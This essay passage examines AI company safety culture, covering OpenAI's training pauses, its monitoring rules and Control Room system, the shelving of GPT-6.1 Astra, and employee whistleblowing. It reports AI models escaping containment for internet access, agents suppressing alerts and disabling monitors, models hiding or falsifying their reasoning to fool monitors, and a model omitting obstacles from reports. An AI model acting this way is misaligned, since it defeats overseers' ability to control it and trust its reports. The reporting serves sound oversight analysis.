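Robinson's complaint is about what happened when everyone followed the usual method. The news accounts of his essay do not report him accusing OpenAI of skipping a required test at any of the 12 launches, and they give no figures for how long the reviews took, so the essay adds little evidence that any particular review was bypassed or compressed.

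That brings Robinson closer to Vaughan than any of the earlier critics. The people who complained about GPT-4o's test week were describing a lapse, while he describes a method in which failures are expected and each one leads to a repair and then the next launch. NASA treated its seals in much the same way. If every failure counts as the method working, it is hard to say what kind of failure would show that the method was wrong.

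There is still a good case for iterative deployment, because some faults appear only when many people use a product, as OpenAI found with the update that flattered its users. The method makes sense as long as the failures are small and reversible. A break-in at another company doesn't meet that condition, and it happened before OpenAI had released all of the models involved.

Robinson's essay also shows that a person can run the routine a dozen times without concluding that it is good enough. It doesn't show whether he objected all along or accepted the pace until the events of 2026 changed his mind. According to Tom's Hardware, he felt he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but the speed of work inside the company made this next to impossible.

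### Two pauses in training

OpenAI did slow down after July, and on one occasion it gave up a launch.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Frontier models' work in its research clusters on tasks where they could run code | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| August | Some training of frontier models | The same |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
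| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers raised concerns about the model |

OpenAI wrote in August that its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Heath (2026) reported in TIME, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that the training pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned run began again on 28 August. Six days later, according to AFP, the company started rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cyberattacks.

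The new rules on monitoring probably mattered more than the pause. SecurityWeek reports that a serious alert immediately brings in security and research staff, who must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for its more powerful models during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, and during evaluations that involve tools.

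This was broadly what the two employees had asked for. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored, so the executives who turned the employees down had been avoiding a real expense. The argument for monitoring had been available before July, but OpenAI changed its practice in response to an attack that became public.

On 20 September, soon after the new system was introduced, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. The monitor caught it within minutes, but according to California's complaint, nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours before people intervened. If that is right and the alert was serious enough for the new 30-minute limit to apply, staff exceeded the limit by an hour and a half.

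OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This time no outside company had suffered anything like the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's threshold for stopping work seems to have fallen since July. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

### The model OpenAI held back

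OpenAI announced on 28 September, during the second pause, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Times attributes the decision to security concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, added that OpenAI had planned a public release in October and that the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope in internal tests.

In this case, the safety check worked as intended. Staff tested a model, found a fault and reported it, and the company abandoned the launch before any customer had used the model. In May 2024, by contrast, safety staff who asked for more time on GPT-4o were reportedly told that the launch date could not change.

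The circumstances made it easier to decide to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Eight days earlier, another model had got past safeguards that OpenAI had added after Hugging Face, and the company would have struggled to explain a launch in the middle of a training pause. GPT-6 Astra was already available, so customers lost only an upgrade. A year earlier, the same test results might not have led to the same decision. Still, GPT-6.1 Astra had done no public harm, and OpenAI could have released it with a warning and promised to fix the fault later, which would have been iterative deployment as Robinson describes it.

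OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, 50 days after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released that reached the High level for speeding up AI research. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

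OpenAI disclosed these results plainly, and thezvi gave it credit for admitting the High rating. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra shows only that the new model was about as well behaved as one OpenAI had already accepted, and comparisons of that kind let NASA's standard drift. OpenAI also used fixed thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the misbehaviour findings thezvi quotes mostly compare the new model with the old one, and the new one was worse on several points. OpenAI released the new model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

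### The November requirements

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these would ideally be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star".

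Six weeks later, on 9 November, OpenAI made part of the aspiration a rule when it announced Control Room, a system that requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report, explains that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces any output. Staff or a monitor can withdraw that permission, which stops the output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too. The system directly addresses the problem of the September run, which had continued for two hours.

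The safety review before internal use that OpenAI described in its 18 November post closes a gap in the 2025 framework, which had required safeguards during development only for Critical models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so even a thorough review just before launch would have come too late.

Before employees can use a model, OpenAI now checks whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. For a public release, the company runs more tests and examines alerts from internal use. Employees can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group handles disagreements about disclosure.

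These stricter rules followed a failure, which counts against normalization. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* had raised the question of whether OpenAI would make its emergency measures permanent, and by November OpenAI had partly done so. But much of the new system relies on monitors. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

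The reported rules also leave open what happens when reviewers and executives disagree. OpenAI now says a model must pass its safety review, but as far as accounts of the November post show, executives can still reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Executives accepted their researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, so that case doesn't show whether a reviewer could have stopped a launch that executives wanted.

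Outside assessors have gained more access to OpenAI but no veto. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in mid-November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. They can see some unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, and will publish findings. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack. The two employees' warnings about monitoring had reached executives in internal messages of this general kind. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them.

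Staff asked for monitoring before the break-in and did not get it, and OpenAI made it compulsory afterwards. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that reviewers had gained influence over releases, but it came during the same crisis. A delay with no recent incident and a competitor about to launch would be stronger evidence. Altman and Brockman seem to expect such a delay to be difficult. In an essay on 30 November, they called for common industry standards so that companies which take longer to test and secure their models do not lose out to faster rivals.

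## What staff did, and what kept others quiet

Employees who thought their company was neglecting safety could complain to a manager, talk to a reporter anonymously, sign a public letter or resign. Each usually requires a greater personal sacrifice than the one before. People at the large developers did all four, but their objections differed. Some objected to a particular review, while others feared the speed of AI development in general or wanted the freedom to warn the public about it.

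### Complaints inside the company

In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI employee, told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and put less effort into racing to improve its models. Altman claimed to agree, but little changed, according to Kokotajlo's account in the NZ Herald. Kokotajlo had also noticed that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board with Microsoft, rarely seemed to slow anything down. The board may have approved whatever it received, or most of it may have been safe enough to approve.

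An executive can agree with a general appeal of this kind and then do nothing. Specific requests sometimes worked better. Murati delayed some launches at the request of safety staff before she refused to delay GPT-4o. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. But the two employees who asked for closer monitoring in 2026 got it only after the break-in at Hugging Face. We probably hear about too few successes, since an employee whose manager fixes the problem has little reason to call a reporter.

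Staff who complain internally may also risk their jobs. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either, but those colleagues may still conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

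### Anonymous sources

Most of what the public knows about how long OpenAI gave its testers comes from people who would not give their names. In May 2025 CNBC added accounts from more than a dozen AI professionals in Silicon Valley, in an article NBC Los Angeles also ran as *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. Some were former employees of the large developers. They said staff faced ever tighter development schedules and felt they had to keep up.

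Experts also told CNBC that companies were taking more shortcuts in safety testing. One of the people it quoted on safety, James White, worked for a firm that audits AI models, so he had a commercial interest in the subject. The article mentions a February memo in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged AI staff to stop "building nanny products". Someone who had read that memo might hesitate to ask for more time for testing.

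In Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills cited a larger group of more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said some models hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

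Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option under consideration, which was to give customers limited access through scientific or business products. However, researchers warned that even internal use carried risks.

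The companies had tested the models and the tests had revealed the problem, so these people were not complaining about a skipped or shortened review. Their worry goes further in one respect than the complaints about GPT-4o or o3, because a model that can deceive its testers might pass a review of any length. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or had lost touch with how serious the risks were. They dreaded a future lapse, so they had evidently not come to accept one. But the two dozen sources had sought out or agreed to talk to a reporter, so we can't infer from them what most of their colleagues thought.

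OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down even to its own disadvantage. Members of Congress reacted quickly to the article. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act.

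### Grok 4 and criticism from rivals

Researchers risk less when they criticize another company, and some do it under their own names. On 9 July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a system card or any other published report on safety tests, although it had signed the Seoul commitments. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless".

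Both men worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged. But Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own release practices. He argued that they at least assessed models in some way before release and wrote down what they found.

The criticism of Grok 4 came three months after OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and Google had been late with its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It suggests that researchers still expected a safety report, since they would probably have said little about Grok 4 if missing reports had come to seem normal. However, doing "something" is a lower standard than finishing the tests and publishing the results by launch day, so researchers may still expect developers to report on safety but expect less of those reports.

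xAI published a model card dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. It covered harmful requests, deception and knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The delay was about twice as long as Google's and half as long as OpenAI's had been for GPT-4o. It isn't clear whether the criticism hurried xAI along, and the posts tell us nothing about what xAI's own testers thought.

### Two open letters

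In June 2024 thirteen people signed an open letter to the AI companies. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. In the letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked for four promises:

- The company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics through equity they had already earned.
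- It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It would let current and former staff raise such concerns in public too, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

The signatories accepted that once a proper anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

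Six of the letter's signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said those four stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign openly.

The letter's signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because those laws focus on illegal activity. The letter does not accuse any company of skipping a safety review, but the argument applies to skipped reviews too. The reviews were voluntary, so an employee who reported in 2024 that a company had ignored its own rules might have been reporting something legal.

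OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She said it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A company hotline meets only part of the second demand, because the signatories also wanted people outside the company to hear the complaints.

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, dates from July 2026 and calls for coordination on the pace of AI development. By the end of August, many Anthropic employees and some of the company's senior leaders had signed it. Signing a letter that your own bosses have signed is much less risky than what the anonymous signatories did in 2024. Wanting the whole industry to slow down is also a different objection from thinking that your company tested its latest model too little, and a person can hold either one without the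 other.

Company leaders took up the second cause, industry-wide limits, far more readily, and they can support it without giving their own reviewers the power to stop a launch. In September Amodei published an essay on pacing AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead, quoting it, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

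### Leaving, and the price of speaking afterwards

Until May 2024, OpenAI employees who resigned could lose a great deal of money by criticizing the company. An exit letter and agreement from OpenAI (2024) describe the process. Staff earned part of their pay in units, a form of equity that became theirs, or "vested", over time. When they left, they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's reporting that in two cases the papers expired after only seven days.

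Anyone who signed the agreement promised not to make disparaging statements that could harm OpenAI's reputation. They also had to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except their lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family. If they broke either promise, OpenAI could seek to recover the equity, along with damages and legal fees, and private arbitrators would hear the dispute. The agreement allowed people to give information to government agencies, but they gave up most legal claims about how OpenAI had treated them, including claims over whistleblowing.

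Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 with vested equity worth roughly $1.7 million, which he estimated was at least about 85% of his family's net worth. To keep it, he had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company publicly or tell people why he was staying quiet. He refused, although he could expect to lose all of the equity. He still could not discuss everything he knew, because a confidentiality agreement from when he joined still bound him.

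In an email to his team, Kokotajlo wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" and was concerned that "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". This is close to what Vaughan described at NASA, and Kokotajlo wrote it at the time, to people who could have contradicted him. But he was criticising the company in general and didn't name any particular review.

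Vox revealed the agreements in May, and OpenAI gave way within about a week. In a memo to former staff, reported by NBC Los Angeles, it said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it, unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, so a few may have remained bound.

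Kokotajlo therefore seems to have lost no equity in the end by refusing, but he could not have known that at the time. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Documents leaked to Vox weaken this defence. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. He may have signed them without reading closely. Jason Kwon, the general counsel, signed the exit letter itself.

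Kokotajlo's resignation had the clearest result of any, a change in how OpenAI treated departing staff rather than in how it reviewed models. Leike and Saunders also left in 2024 over the company's priorities. According to Kokotajlo's count in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of future, more general AI systems remained by August. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", though he could not speak for all of their reasons.

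Some who left since then have gone to unusual lengths to show that they aren't speaking for money. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Sharma and Robinson, who also resigned in 2026, criticized their companies' culture more than any single missed test.

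### What the law protects now

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, their employer may not punish them for reporting it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

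The act requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so it can protect a tester who reports that the company skipped a step. A tester at OpenAI who thinks a one-week review was too short has a weaker case, because the company's framework sets no minimum length. That tester would need grounds to believe that the short review had left a catastrophic danger in place.

The act also makes it easier to prove that a company fired someone for speaking up, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as difficult. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. But the act doesn't protect people who go to the press, as most of the sources in these episodes did, and it may not cover an engineer outside the safety teams who hears about a skipped test.

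Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees of AI companies, and independent contractors, who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

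Congress could also replace California's rules. The draft Great American AI Act, published in June 2026, included whistleblower protections, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Its authors later split it into several bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would turn the state laws on frontier AI safety into federal ones. Whether employees would gain or lose depends on which of California's protections survive in the final text.

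### Why silence is hard to read

Most employees of these companies have never complained in public. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI and helped build its programming tool Codex, gave a more favourable account in an essay published in July 2025, shortly after he left. He wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's critics online. He said many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, and less on theoretical ones such as an AI system seeking power. He thought OpenAI should publish more of this work.

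French-Owen's account is useful because he had no quarrel with OpenAI, and he may well be right that outsiders underestimate how much safety work it does. But a company can employ many safety staff and still give them too little time before a launch. French-Owen, a product engineer, described building Codex in a seven-week sprint but didn't say how long its safety review took or whether the reviewers were satisfied.

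The largest collective act by OpenAI's staff was in support of Altman. After the directors removed him in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The directors had not told staff about the missing approvals for GPT-4 and the Indian test, and the signatories complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its allegations. A few employees had heard about the Indian test, but most didn't know enough to condone it, so the letter is not proof that staff didn't mind the missing approvals.

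They also had other reasons to sign. Employees would soon have been able to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. With nearly everyone else signing, a person who refused would have stood out. Murati and Sutskever both signed, although each had privately doubted that year whether Altman should lead the development of highly advanced AI, according to Fortune (2025), which draws on Karen Hao's reporting. Since they signed despite these doubts, the other signatures are weak evidence of what people thought of Altman's approach to safety.

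Someone who says nothing about a thin review may have accepted such reviews as normal, but there are at least four other explanations.

| Why a person stays quiet | Who it might describe | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Short reviews have come to seem normal | An executive who has seen several hurried launches pass without trouble | Messages that cite those launches as a reason to hurry the next one |
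| They believe the review was good enough | The OpenAI representative who defended the GPT-4o tests | Reasons that concern the tests themselves, given in private as well as in public |
| They don't know what happened | Most signatories of the November 2023 letter | Surprise or anger when they find out |
| They are afraid | The four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously in 2024 | More complaints once they have anonymity or legal protection |
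| They would lose money | Former staff who signed OpenAI's exit agreement | Criticism that begins after the company releases them or they sell their shares |

One person can fit several rows. Money may also affect what people believe, not only what they are willing to say. Kokotajlo told Goldman that a company's idea of a reasonable view depends on what the majority thinks and on "the incentives that the people are under". An employee with a million dollars in shares may sincerely find the arguments for an early launch convincing. Employees can also keep a financial interest in the company after they leave. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (July 2026) described a former OpenAI researcher who had $700,000 of equity in the company and considered the company overvalued. He said so publicly, but others in his position might prefer not to.

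A confidential survey of people who still work at the companies would be better evidence than either the critics' accounts or their colleagues' silence. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees for Opus 4.6, but it asked what the model could do, not whether they trusted the review. CNBC and Axios spoke to more people, but neither claimed to have a representative sample. An outside body would have to run the survey, because staff might not believe an employer's promise of anonymity. It would need to ask testers how long their last review took, how long they thought it needed, and whether they would have told a manager if the two differed. If it repeated the survey every year, a fall in the time testers thought they needed could be an early sign that standards were slipping, unless better tools explained it.
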